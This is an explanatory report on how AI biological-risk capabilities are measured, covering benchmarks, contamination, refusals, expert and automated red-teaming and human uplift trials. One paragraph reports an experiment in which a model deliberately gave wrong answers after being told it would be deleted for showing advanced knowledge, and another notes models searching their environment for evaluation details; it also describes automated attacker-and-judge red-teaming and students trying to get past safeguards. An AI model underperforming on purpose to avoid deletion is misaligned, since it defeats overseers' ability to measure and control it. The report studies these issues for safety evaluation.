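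Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the models' training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that this can inflate apparent ability. WMDP has been public since 2024, so newer models may well have seen it. But leakage would have to be extensive to explain a large rise. A model that would otherwise score 70% would need to have memorised 40% of the questions to reach 82%. Earlier models scored about the same on the 122 unpublished questions as on the public ones, so a gap that appeared only in newer models would suggest memorisation.

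### Why a score may be too low

Refusals can make a model's score understate what it knows. On the VCT and on the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, Reflection AI marked any answer that did not match the key as wrong and did not count refusals separately, so a model that declined to answer got the same mark as one that did not know.

The company did count refusals on World-Class Biology. Beam refused 4.9% of the time and scored 37.9%, so its score without refusals could have been anywhere from 37.9% to 42.8%. Reflection AI instead calculated accuracy on only the answered questions, which gave 39.8% and moved Beam from eighth place to sixth. The weakness of this method is that each model is marked on a different selection of questions.

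Refusals probably had little effect on most of the other open-weight scores. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a separate question set that measures only whether a model refuses when it should. Reflection AI tested models on the set's 398 high-risk requests and 144 harmless ones. Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model, refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%, but none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. Models that answer most high-risk requests are unlikely to refuse many questions on the VCT, which leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Refusals distort scores more for closed models with strict safeguards, as OpenAI's results for two models with identical weights showed.

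A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Reflection AI found some signs of test recognition in biology when it gave models a DNA design task and software tools, then read their reasoning. Several models speculated about how the task would be marked. Beam and Inkling 1T searched the computer the most for information about the evaluation, but found nothing that helped. These models were apparently trying to get a better mark rather than underperform. These behaviours did not predict success either. Inkling 1T got a perfect score, but so did GLM-5.2, which did no searching and barely discussed marking.

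In a separate experiment on loss of control, Reflection AI tested for deliberate underperformance by telling models that they would be deleted if they showed advanced knowledge. Beam gave wrong answers often enough for the company to study the behaviour, and another model monitoring its output detected it with high accuracy. GLM-5.3-Flash seldom reacted this way. The experiment shows that a model can hide what it knows when given a reason to, but it did not concern biology in particular. Neither experiment found a model underperforming on a biology question set of its own accord.

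Deliberate underperformance on WMDP-Bio would be easy to notice if it pushed a model's score well below chance. Random guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so a score of 15% would mean that the model was identifying the correct answers and avoiding them. This check would not detect a model that deliberately lowered its score to a plausible 60%.

### What the question already contains

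The specialists who write these questions do part of the user's work. Cai explains that in the VCT, the testers describe a laboratory problem, give the model the necessary information and ask which factors matter. A beginner might not have collected that information or might not know that it matters. The VCT also covers only one exchange, so it cannot test whether a model would ask for a missing detail or whether the user would understand the reply.

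A correct answer also does not show that anyone could act on it. Ho and Berg discuss two reasons sceptics give for doubting that language models add much biological risk. One is that laboratory work requires physical skill, which people acquire through practice. The other is that it requires equipment and premises that are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of physical skill, but accept that question sets hardly test either obstacle.

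The 22.1% score came from expert virologists, so it cannot serve as a baseline for novices. Some researchers have given such questions to novices with AI help, which turns the question set into a written uplift trial.

### Open answers and machine marking

One response to these problems is to drop the multiple-choice format. World-Class Biology requires written answers to research problems. Experts wrote a rubric for each question that lists what a good answer must contain and which errors count against it. Marking these answers by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use a language model to mark them against the rubric.

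Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested this approach at the research organisation RAND. They asked 11 language models to write instructions for common laboratory techniques and used an automated grader to mark them against rubrics. In preliminary checks, the grader did about as well as human experts. The team said they needed a more rigorous study to draw firm conclusions, and they still had problems with the rubrics, such as how to mark the order of steps. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest, but both have long been superseded, so the marking method is now of more interest than the ranking.

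Testers who use automated marking must also choose which model acts as judge. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI used the majority vote of three models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which were also among the 13 models being tested. A majority vote limits the harm if one model favours its own answers, but all three may miss the same errors. To follow Chouldechova and colleagues' advice on judges, testers would need to compare the jury's marks with those of human experts separately for each model tested.

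Other testers have moved from asking questions to setting whole tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives a model software tools and asks it to complete multi-step biological work on a computer. This is closer to real use, but some of the tasks are already too easy. On the DNA design task, which has ten items, 11 of Reflection AI's 13 models solved every item at least once in three attempts. Results can also depend heavily on whether average or best scores are used. On a harder task from the same set, Beam averaged 27.9% and came eleventh, but when only its best attempt at each item counted, it scored 51.6% and came fifth.

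### Questions built from a threat model

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that most question sets test whether a model is right, but not whether it is more useful than older sources of information. They also object that existing sets don't distinguish between attackers with different levels of capability and leave out the non-biological parts of an attack, such as avoiding detection.

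The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has 1,010 open-ended prompts. Its developers started from a threat model, a description of what an attacker would have to do at each stage, and looked for prompts that people could not answer with ordinary search tools. This selection gives the benchmark a rough baseline of what people can find by searching, although the baseline will go out of date as search improves.

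In a pilot with one open-weight model, 15 experts rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public. They also estimated how likely a typical user would be to accept each answer. This estimate addresses a weakness of ordinary question sets, but it is still an expert's guess about users the pilot did not observe.

Having experts read the answers removes much of the appeal of fixed sets, because each expert had 200 to 400 answers to read and a developer would have to repeat that work for every new model. However, human readers do catch odd failures, such as the few cases in which the pilot model mistook the name of a bacterium for Brussels sprouts.

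### What developers leave out of their reports

Even a good set is hard to interpret if the developer publishes only a score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and drew up a standard for reporting chemical and biological question sets. It asks developers to state, among other things:

- how many questions the set has, how they mark the answers and what a typical question looks like
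- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards switched on, and how they tried to get its best performance
- how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is
- which people provided the human comparison, and under what conditions
- which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability

McCaslin and colleagues say that published reports often omit basic details of method. Some describe a model as better than the average human without specifying which humans they mean, and some give no human comparison. Readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects weak ability, poor elicitation or active safeguards. Developers also alter published question sets. OpenAI, for example, turned ProtocolQA into an open-ended test for its model o3, which made it harder and more realistic but no longer comparable with the original. McCaslin and colleagues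 accept such changes if the developer documents them.

Developers can reasonably keep private the details that could help an attacker. The standard recommends that they show these details to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it with a weak question set. Its most demanding items concern the decision rule: developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they recorded this in advance. xAI's framework contains such a rule, which allows the company to deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That rule is clear, but it applies to what the model refuses and sets no limit on what it knows.

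## Evidence from experts who question models freely

In expert red-teaming, a specialist can follow up on the model's answers, sometimes for hours, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. The result therefore depends on how the specialist runs the session as well as on the model.

### How a session runs

An expert starts a session with a goal. A master brewer, for example, might want to know whether a model could guide a beginner through brewing a drinkable batch. She opens with a broad question to see what the model offers by itself, then asks for whatever is missing, such as a quantity, a reason or a substitute for an ingredient. When a reply contains a mistake, she decides whether to point it out. At the end, she reads the whole conversation and judges how much it would help a beginner.

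What the session measures depends on which of the model's mistakes the expert corrects. Suppose the model's plan contains four errors and a beginner would notice only one. The finished plan shows what a brewer could get from the model if she corrects all four, and what a beginner could get if she corrects only that one. Readers can't tell which she did from the finished plan alone, so testers need to record which facts came from her.

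Experts usually give their final judgement as ratings. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes the criteria at Faculty, an AI company that tests models for developers. They include how easily someone could act on the answers, how accurate and detailed the answers are, how willing the model was to help and how much harm could follow. Willingness needs a separate rating, just as refusals need a separate count on a question set. Clarke reports that experts sometimes have only ten hours to explore a whole field of misuse, so they can follow only a few lines of questioning in depth.

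### A threat that no model had read about

Testing whether a model can reveal a new danger is hard, because testers need a danger that experts understand but nobody has published. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had such a case in late 2024 as a co-author of a forthcoming technical report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Before it came out, he tested whether a model could help other biologists work out the report's conclusions.

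*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt 2025; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) describes the experiment. Esvelt recruited 12 people with graduate training in biology who did not know about the report. He randomly assigned ten to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two to use web search alone. They had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such a bacterium. Language models then marked the answers against a 100-point rubric that Esvelt had drawn from the report. They also marked a 2010 magazine article as a baseline for easily found information.

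In a later part, Esvelt questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, himself. He tried not to give away anything that would earn points on the rubric, and submitted each model's summary after 15 minutes.

| Source of the answer | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Sonnet and web search | 10 | 28.5 (average) |
| Biologists with web search only | 2 | 43.5 (average) |
| Magazine article from 2010 | 1 | 36 |
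| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 1 | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 1 | 5 |

Esvelt found no significant difference between the two groups of biologists, but groups of ten and two could hardly have produced one. There are 66 ways to pick two people out of 12, so if the model made no difference, the two web-only participants would have a 1 in 66 chance of taking the top two places and the same chance of taking the bottom two, or about 3% in total. A test based on rankings would therefore reach the usual 5% significance level only if one of those two outcomes occurred.

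The averages are just as uncertain. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the model's effect would run from a loss of 41 points to a gain of 11. Two groups of six would have narrowed the interval by about a quarter with the same total sample size.

The contrast between 28.5 and 80 is more informative. A mistaken claim by Sonnet led most of the participants away from important factors, and they largely accepted its answers. Esvelt asked it to give examples, explain its reasoning further and reconsider, whether or not its replies were correct. His result shows that Sonnet could reason its way to most of the report's conclusions.

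It is less clear how much Esvelt steered the model. He says his score almost certainly benefited from his ability to avoid irrelevant tangents. The same approach got almost nothing from Haiku, a weaker model, but this is only a partial check because he could not be sure he had helped both models equally. A stronger check would have uninformed biologists use the same general follow-ups, such as asking for examples and asking the model to reconsider. Persistence would explain the difference if their scores rose to about 80, but Esvelt's own knowledge probably would if they stayed near 30.

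Esvelt proposes four stages of model ability. At Stage 1, a model cannot reason about a threat even when an expert who knows of it asks the questions. At Stage 2, it can reason about the threat with that expert asking, at Stage 3 with an expert who does not know of the threat, and at Stage 4 with someone unskilled. He places Haiku at Stage 1 and Sonnet at Stage 2. But if a quarter of trained biologists could have identified the threat with Sonnet's help, there would still be about a 6% chance that all ten participants missed it.

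The stages could give developers an early warning, because informed experts might get dangerous reasoning from a model before anyone else could. Esvelt cautions that a new model might skip a stage and that other threats might be easier to work out than the one from mirror bacteria. All 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could flourish in the wild. Results from the same test would be hard to interpret for newer models, which may have learned the answer from the published report.

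### The transcripts of 2026

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported on more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. It also reported that in the summer of 2025 a developer hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a model before release. Relman said the model went from laboratory work to planning an attack, and was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". He said the developer, which he could not name, added some safeguards afterwards, but he considered them insufficient.

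A fixed scoring key does not score information that a model volunteers, so a benchmark would probably miss what Relman describes. However, outsiders cannot check his account without the transcript or the name of the model.

The newspaper showed the shared transcripts to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could follow instructions for making a virus, but worried about what experienced people could do with AI.

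OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found that the information in its model's answers was public and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible text is different from what a person would need to act.

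These replies are fair objections, but they do not show how much uplift the models gave. Public information can still be hard to find and combine. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Neither the scientists' transcripts nor the companies' replies include a baseline that would measure that difference.

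The scientists also chose which conversations to share, and the article does not report how many others produced nothing useful. Esvelt, who supplied several, wants developers to restrict more biological information, while the companies have a commercial interest in defending their products. One anonymous scientist received 8,000 words of instructions and thought they could significantly help someone with malicious intent, even though they were not entirely accurate. That would depend on whether the person could find and correct the errors.

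The article also mentions a physician in India whom police accused of preparing a toxin for an attack. An investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. The case suggests that would-be attackers use these tools, but not that the tools helped him get further. OpenAI said that, according to public reports, he had sought information that was already online.

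### What follow-up questions can find

Free questioning can show whether a model's advice on one step fits its advice on the next. A model might recommend a yeast suited to one kind of beer and a fermentation temperature suited to another. Each answer could be marked correct on a fixed test, but using them together would ruin the batch. A brewer who asks for the whole plan can spot the conflict. She can then say that one ingredient is unavailable and see whether the model changes the later steps to match.

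Free questioning can also show whether a model recovers from its mistakes. Haiku kept repeating a false claim even when Esvelt repeatedly asked it to explain and give examples, whereas Sonnet developed its reasoning when he questioned it further. A test that marked only their first answers might have shown little difference between them.

Question sets also cover planning poorly. Götting told Transformer that testers understand the operational side of weapons development less well than the laboratory side. A question writer can include planning problems but must decide beforehand which approaches count as correct, while an expert who questions the model freely can judge an approach that nobody expected.

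### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Experts who read the same conversation may disagree about how dangerous it is because they disagree about how much of biology can be put into words. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to explain. Many safety assessments treat it as a barrier that text alone cannot overcome. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access.

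Some developers have tried to test for hands-on knowledge directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice set with troubleshooting questions that only people who have tried the procedure themselves should be able to answer. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

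*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that reliance on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks gives false reassurance. It begins with a Norwegian extremist who had no formal scientific training but taught himself to make explosives with the help of online sources. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

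Brent and McKelvey break technical success into elements that a model can describe, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. By their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can put it into words. They questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the models' guidance accurate. In an earlier version of the paper, they also object that benchmarks do not measure the help models can give to people who already have skills.

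The Norwegian case weakens the claim that complex technical work always requires an apprenticeship. But it is a single success in chemistry, and people who tried something similar and failed are less likely to become case studies. The man also succeeded without a language model. If written sources are enough, the danger is greater than sceptics believe, but people can also do more without a model, so a model may add less. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues cannot settle how much a model adds, because they show what models can explain but do not test what people could do with the explanation.

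Ouagrham-Gormley gives the strongest reply to Brent and McKelvey in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, although she does not mention them. She argues that instructions omit skills their writers may not know they have, and that users must adapt them to local equipment and conditions. In one Soviet weapons programme, a production plant received detailed protocols and samples but could not make the product until scientists from the design institute came to work there. Even then, adapting the process took three more years. She adds that novices cannot recognise errors in a model's advice, and that an attacker would have to make many separate stages work together.

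The Soviet example is strong evidence against treating a document as a substitute for skill, since even trained staff struggled. However, the staff could not ask the document questions, and industrial production is a larger task than some attackers would attempt. Her point about novices applies more directly to red-teaming, because an expert can recognise and correct a mistake that would have stopped a beginner.

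*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides the problem more precisely into physical skill, such as handling a pipette; undocumented adjustments that people could describe; and knowledge that comes from combining several fields. A model might help with the last two but do little for physical skill. Ouagrham-Gormley would accept only part of this, because she thinks some shared knowledge exists only while a team works together. Götting suggests that people may call some knowledge tacit because they cannot hold all the pieces in their heads without years of experience, while a model can.

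Experiments with novices give some support to this division. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models often reached expert level on computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) concluded that high benchmark scores may overstate how much models help in a laboratory. Participants in that study rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

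### Failed attempts, agreement and repetition

The worst result depends partly on the number of attempts, so red-teamers should report every conversation, including refusals, dead ends and plans with fatal errors. They should also report the time spent, since one expert may hold five long conversations and another fifty short ones.

Experts' ratings need a separate check. Suppose two experts each classify 10% of conversations as dangerous. If they chose at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly because both would call harmless conversations harmless. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

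κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the experts agree on 91% of conversations and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Experts can disagree substantially in practice. For example, Esvelt thought a biologist could easily adapt one of Claude's answers to harm people, and Sanderford disagreed. Experts could disagree like this because they imagine different users, which is another reason to specify the attacker in advance.

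Even experts who agree on ratings may hold different conversations. Clarke notes that two people who start with the same question can quickly diverge, which makes it hard to compare models or versions of one model. Having several experts question each model would reveal some of this variation. Repeating an old session word for word would not solve the problem, because follow-ups written for one model's answers may make no sense with another's. Outsiders also cannot repeat a session when both the questions and the model are confidential.

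### Programs that play the user

Automated questioning can produce many more conversations and record them all. Faculty and SecureBio developed the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System (ARES) to help experts automate their questioning. The expert chooses a topic, and the program writes opening questions and plays the user over several rounds. Another component rates each conversation and gives reasons for the rating, with citations. ARES then uses the openings that led to high ratings to write the next batch. The expert can take over any conversation at any point.

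Clarke describes how seven SecureBio experts tested two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each expert used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, and the order varied to reduce the effect of practice. The experts generated hundreds of conversations across their ARES sessions, compared with a median of five per session in the chat window, though some of those chat conversations ran to 50 messages.

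The experts generally gave the models higher risk ratings when they used ARES, but not every difference was statistically significant. The clearest increase was in the models' willingness to help. This may only be because there were more conversations, which gave experts more chances to see rare behaviour. Several experts said ARES found more detailed answers, but manual questioning remained better for creative or subtle lines of inquiry.

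This comparison tested experts with and without ARES, so it does not show how well ARES would perform without experts. The experts had mixed trust in its automated ratings, and Clarke says the ratings need closer alignment with human judgement. His account, which comes from the company that built ARES, gives no figure for how closely the ratings match human judgement. It also does not show whether the method works on models with stronger safeguards.

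ARES builds on successful openings, so the share of dangerous conversations in a run does not estimate how often an ordinary user would have one. Testers could get closer to such an estimate by reporting the first batch separately, since feedback has not yet affected its questions. The openings would still have to resemble what real users ask.

Dalal, Kasarla and Laino (2026), in *Biorisk-gym*, describe a much smaller prototype that three students built at a weekend hackathon with $15 of computing credit. One model plays the attacker, a second answers and a third judges each answer. The students ran three models through 12 scenarios of six turns each, with two scenarios for each of six stages of an attack. The judge rated engagement, specificity and accuracy from 1 to 4, and the program combined them:

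score = engagement × (specificity + accuracy) / 32

| Model | Average highest score | Scenarios with the highest score after the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.716 | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.458 | 4 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.047 | 0 of 12 |

Dalal and colleagues call this an uplift score, but it has no comparison group and combines a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers. A fully engaged model with mediocre answers (4 × 4 / 32) and a reluctant model with excellent ones (2 × 8 / 32) would both score 0.5.

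The researchers conclude that single-question tests underestimate risk, because 14 of the 36 conversations reached their highest score after the first turn. But if scores varied at random across six turns, the highest would come after the first turn in five of every six conversations on average, or 10 of 12. Llama's result was also 10 of 12, so it does not show that persistence drew out more help. A fairer test would compare one six-turn conversation with six separate opening questions.

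Sonnet's average is also below the lowest possible score on the stated scale, which is 1 × 2 / 32, or about 0.063. The reported standard error equals the average, as it would if eleven conversations scored zero and one scored about 0.56. The judge therefore probably gave refusals a zero. If so, most of Sonnet's conversations had no real peak, and the table's last column means little for them.

Nobody checked Biorisk-gym's scores against human experts' judgements. The paper names Haiku as the judge in one place and appears to name Llama in another, and both were among the models tested. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a weak judge might accept instructions with subtle errors, and that a weak attacker might ask about things that sound dangerous but do not matter. They recommend comparing Biorisk-gym's judgements with experts' before anyone relies on its results.

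Esvelt proposes using "prompter" models to explore many conversations and "spotter" models, trained by leading biologists, to search the transcripts for particular threats known only to those biologists. This could help a developer detect a known but unpublished danger, although the spotters would miss threats they had not been trained to recognise.

Programs also need to imitate users realistically. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that measuring a model alone can mislead, because scientists and AI systems increasingly work together and influence each other. A simulated beginner may ask clearer questions than a real one and notice errors that a real one would miss. Dalal and colleagues suggest recording people as they attempt a task with an expert's help, then identifying which pieces of information separated those who succeeded from those who failed. An automated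 judge could check a model's answers for that information, but most trials have few successes, so the list of what to check for would be uncertain.

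## Controlled trials with written tasks

Uplift trials have a baseline, which expert red-teaming lacks. The cheapest trials give participants written tasks, such as answering questions or drafting a plan.

### Two trials from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND in which 15 teams of three played would-be attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Eight experts rated each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, so a plan rated 9 and 1 would score 3, rather than the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

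RAND's trial found no statistically significant difference between teams with a model and teams with the internet alone. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), who ran a much larger trial at Amazon, give RAND's p-value as 0.64 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. If the models had no effect, a difference at least as large would arise 64% of the time. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. If both figures are right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so a modest benefit remained possible. The groups were also uneven, because three extra teams with little or no biological experience all had a model and no similar team worked with the internet alone.

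OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 experts, who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Everyone completed five tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

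GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students. Neither gain was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Five outcomes on five tasks in two groups make 50 tests, so correcting for all of them would require a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome. Someone who had pre-registered only that outcome could have reported uplift from the same data. OpenAI also points out that such corrections guard against false alarms, while missing a danger may be far worse in a safety test.

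The larger gain among experts does not show that expertise makes a model more useful, because the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. Some students spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards.

### Novices with several models

The next large trial used stronger models and gave people much more time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities studied two groups of novices. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks on a computer. Most did one task, either with or without models.

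The tasks came from eight sets. Six are described above: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, World-Class Biology, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench. The other two were Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and a long virology design task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the design task. People in the AI condition could consult several models and compare their answers. The main models available were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

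The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which differs from the ratio U. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a U of about 3.4. With a 5% baseline, the ends of the interval correspond to success rates of 12% and 27%, or a U between 2.4 and 5.3. The uplift is large on either measure, but the gap between the measures grows as the baseline rises. With a 50% baseline, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a success rate of 81% and a U of only 1.6.

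Novices with AI did better than the comparison group on seven of the eight sets. The widest gap was on a coding task from ABC-Bench, where novices with AI averaged 77.8% and the comparison group averaged 16.7%. On another ABC-Bench task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

The exception was the long virology task, on which people with AI averaged 53.4% and people without it 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that AI showed no advantage here because they gave everyone the published paper that the task was built around. If they are right, the models helped on the other tasks largely by finding and explaining the relevant source, and the measured uplift would have been smaller if the comparison group had been given a good reading list.

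Only ten people produced all the trial's results on the six question sets, so a few unusually capable or careless participants could have shifted them. Because everyone worked both with and without the models, participants may also have learned some biology from the models and used it later when working without them, which would make the uplift look smaller. Participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, whereas a real attacker would have a strong reason to persist.

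The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They used language models to check the participants' notes for signs of difficulty, and people do not always write down what got in their way. Questions from sets such as the VCT also contain little that would warrant a refusal.

### The model alone and the novice using it

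The trial also recorded how well the models did alone. On the human pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% with only the internet and 41.3% with AI, while the models alone averaged 41.1%. AI greatly improved the novices' scores, but they added almost nothing to what the models achieved alone. On two other question sets, novices with AI scored much lower than the best model alone.

| Question set | Novices with AI | AI alone | Novices' score divided by AI's |
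|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early. This is a simpler explanation for the result on the set than the researchers' view that people add something on less structured questions. The set also had only 18 questions with one participant each, so one more correct answer would have raised the score by more than five points.

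The gap on the VCT has attracted the most attention. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, compares the novices' 28% with scores of 55% to 61% for models working alone. The novices' figure is correct (they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it), but they used models from mid-2025, while the 55% to 61% range is for the latest models at the time of the article. The difference of about 30 points therefore includes roughly a year of progress in the models as well as what the novices failed to get out of theirs. The 43.8% that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites for an earlier frontier model is probably a closer comparison. It would put the gap at about 16 points, although the novices answered only 60 of the test's 322 questions.

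The novices' 27.7% also exceeded the expert virologists' 22.2%, but the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The 5.5-point lead could also easily be chance. Two novices answered each of the 60 questions, so at most 120 answers came from people with AI, which makes the standard error at least about 4 points. On the molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5%, ahead of the novices.

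### Why more rounds can give a worse answer

It may seem strange that someone could consult several models for an hour and do worse than a single direct question to one of them. Suppose the model would answer a share m of the questions correctly. The novice keeps a share k of its correct answers and discards the rest, and manages to fix a share f of its wrong ones. Then

novice's score = mk + (1 − m)f

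If the model is right half the time, and the novice keeps 80% of its correct answers and fixes 5% of its mistakes, the novice scores 42.5%. To beat the model, the novice must fix more answers than they spoil, which gets harder as models improve. When a model is right 80% of the time, a novice who discards a tenth of its correct answers must fix 40% of its mistakes to break even.

On the molecular biology test, the novices' score was 51% of the best model's. If they saw that model's answer to every question and never corrected a mistake, they must have failed to submit about half of its correct answers. All-or-nothing marking means that small errors can cause a loss this large. If a novice received a correct answer about six statements and had a 10% chance of wrongly changing each one, all six would still be correct only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

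The participants' notes partly fit this explanation. About 83% described checking a model's answers, and 52% were unsure which model to believe. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But the novices may often not have received the best available answer. They spread their questions across many models, and even the most popular, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of the messages. The novices had to guess which model was best, whereas the researchers could identify it after marking the answers.

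How the novices asked their questions also matters. In a direct test, the model receives the specialist's whole question, but a novice who asks about one option at a time or paraphrases the problem may leave out the detail that decides the answer. Longer conversations also let a user's mistaken ideas influence the model. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's evaluators found that the company's models often encouraged and elaborated on experts' unworkable proposals instead of suggesting alternatives.

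Extra rounds still helped people who had started badly. On most question sets, participants with AI scored higher when they spent longer on a question, while scores without AI hardly changed. Scale AI concludes that risk depends on how well people use a model as well as on the model's capability. But users can improve quickly, and a novice who learned to paste in the whole question and trust the reply could close most of the gap in an afternoon. This would help less in a real project, where the user would have to work out what to ask and which replies to trust. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

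### Amazon's trial of whole plans

People who answer separate questions correctly may still be unable to put together a plan, so Gupta and colleagues asked novices to plan a complete attack. Their study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. The 139 people in the biology part had taken at least one college course in microbiology or a related subject but had not finished a degree in the field. They all used the same scenario, with a lone attacker, a small budget and a goal of at least 100 serious infections.

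| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) | People in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan with the internet | Revised it with the model | 45 |
| B | Wrote a plan with the internet | Did not take part | 45 |
| C | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part | 49 |

This arrangement separates two kinds of help. The researchers measured help with a new plan, which they call generative uplift, by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans from groups A and B. They measured help with improving a plan, or revisionist uplift, by comparing group A's revised plans with the same people's originals. The distinction matters because a model might be good at producing a first draft but poor at finding faults in someone else's, or the reverse. In at least one of the four fields, the two effects were statistically significant and went in opposite directions.

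The comparison for new plans is sounder because all the groups had the same amount of time. In the other comparison, group A had the model but also four more hours and a fresh look at its work, so some of the improvement might have happened without AI. If group B had returned to revise its plans with the internet, the researchers could have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the extra time and second look.

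It is also unclear whether people with the model could search the internet, because Gupta and colleagues say the groups without it had internet access "instead". If group C had only the model, the trial compared the model with the internet, and its result would understate the benefit to an attacker who used both.

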